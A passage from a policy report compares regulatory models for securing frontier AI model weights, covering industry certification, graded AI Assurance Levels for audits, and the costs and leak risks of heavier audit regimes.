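| Model | Main checks | Security achieved | Burden on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | Audits, inspections and government penetration tests | High | High |
| Authorisation to sell AI to the federal government, as an extension of FedRAMP | Outside audits and vulnerability scans | Medium | Medium |
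| Certification led by the industry | Outside audits and vulnerability scans | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | No compulsory checks | Low | Low |

Industry-led certification rates only medium-low on security because developers would join voluntarily. If the members considered requiring an isolated network that would delay each new model by several months, any member could leave and release its model first, with some damage to its reputation. To keep its members, the organisation would probably choose a weaker requirement. However, developers would bring technical knowledge to the rules and might follow them more willingly if they had helped write them.

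This certification would in some ways be more demanding than SOC 2 or ISO 27001, because its members would share security requirements designed for AI, report incidents, and face public disclosure if they failed to comply. The existing certificates would therefore presumably rate no higher as protection for weights. All these ratings are the researchers' judgements about regimes that don't yet exist, so they are better for comparing the regimes than for predicting how well any would work.

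Only the government-enforced model explicitly aims to protect against states. It also adds government penetration testers, who may know attack methods that no commercial firm has seen. But a government could offer such tests without adopting the whole model. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving developers more access to government penetration testing and staff vetting under the self-regulation model. Developers with poor security might not volunteer, but those that did would get evidence that neither a SOC 2 nor an ISO 27001 audit is designed to provide.

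Federal policy is currently closest to self-regulation. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment that includes independent audits and strong internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the result a self-regulatory framework.

### Grading the audit itself

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes grading audits, whereas RAND's security levels grade attackers. The paper argues that publishing information isn't enough, because many important details should stay confidential and require expertise to interpret. Independent auditors would examine these details, verify the developer's claims about safety and security, compare its practices with relevant standards, and publish their conclusions.

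The four AI Assurance Levels describe how rigorous an audit is, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. AAL-1 is an audit of a system over a limited time. AAL-4 is continuous verification designed to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

If a developer claims that nobody can read its weights without two approvals, an auditor doing a short audit might interview staff, inspect the settings and check some of the year's approvals, as a good SOC 2 auditor would. This could take a few weeks. The auditor would rely on the developer to identify the systems that hold the weights.

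To verify the same claim continuously against a dishonest developer, the auditor would need access records that the developer could not alter and a way to find undisclosed copies of the weights, which might mean monitoring the data centres themselves. This would require permanent staff and much deeper access. Ordinary auditors depend heavily on what their clients show them, and a developer with billions of dollars at stake in a launch could have reason to mislead them, though the extra effort may seem excessive for an honest company.

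An AAL indicates how much confidence an audit provides, while a RAND security level (SL) indicates how well a developer protects its model weights. A reader would need both grades. An AAL-4 audit could establish with great confidence that a developer had reached only SL2. A short AAL-1 audit might find that another developer had the safeguards for SL4, but leave more doubt about whether they all worked.

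### The case against heavier regimes

The auditor's fee is probably the smallest cost. At $3,000 a day, a security test of 300 working days would cost $900,000. Changing the developer's systems or interrupting its work could cost far more. If inspectors required the 50,000-chip cluster in the earlier example to stop for two weeks, the idle chips alone would cost $33.6 million. Strict access rules also slow research, even when no one is attacking.

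Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict requirements could limit innovation, keep small firms out and weaken American companies against foreign competitors. California and Illinois reduce the risk to small firms by imposing their main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The concern about foreign competition is harder to dismiss, although a country gains little from a faster developer if a rival state steals that developer's models.

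Good assessors are scarce. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want compulsory AI audits, while lawmakers are still learning what the work involves. The number of people needed for security tests may be manageable. If each of 15 developers underwent one test a year that took 300 working days of labor, the total would be 4,500 days, which would require about 20 full-time testers. But people with the skills to imitate a state attacker are hard to find, since AI developers and intelligence agencies also want to hire them. A law that required too many audits too soon could push developers towards assessors who only check paperwork.

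Audits also give more people sensitive information. An auditor who understands a developer's defences well enough to judge them knows much of what a thief would want to know, and may write it down. In the earlier example of 50 people who could approve operations on the weights, giving ten auditors the same access would raise the chance of at least one spy from about 39% to about 45%.

But auditors rarely need that much access. They can inspect settings and logs without being able to read the weights, and testers can try to steal a dummy file. Illinois lets developers require auditors to work on the developers' premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. These restrictions reduce the risk of a leak but make it harder for another expert to check the auditor's work later.

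Regulators' files would also be a target. The EU's AI Office could end up with descriptions of the defences of every leading developer that signs the Code, and one intrusion there might help an attacker against all of them. A regulator could lower this risk by reading the most sensitive evidence at the developer's offices and keeping only its own conclusions.
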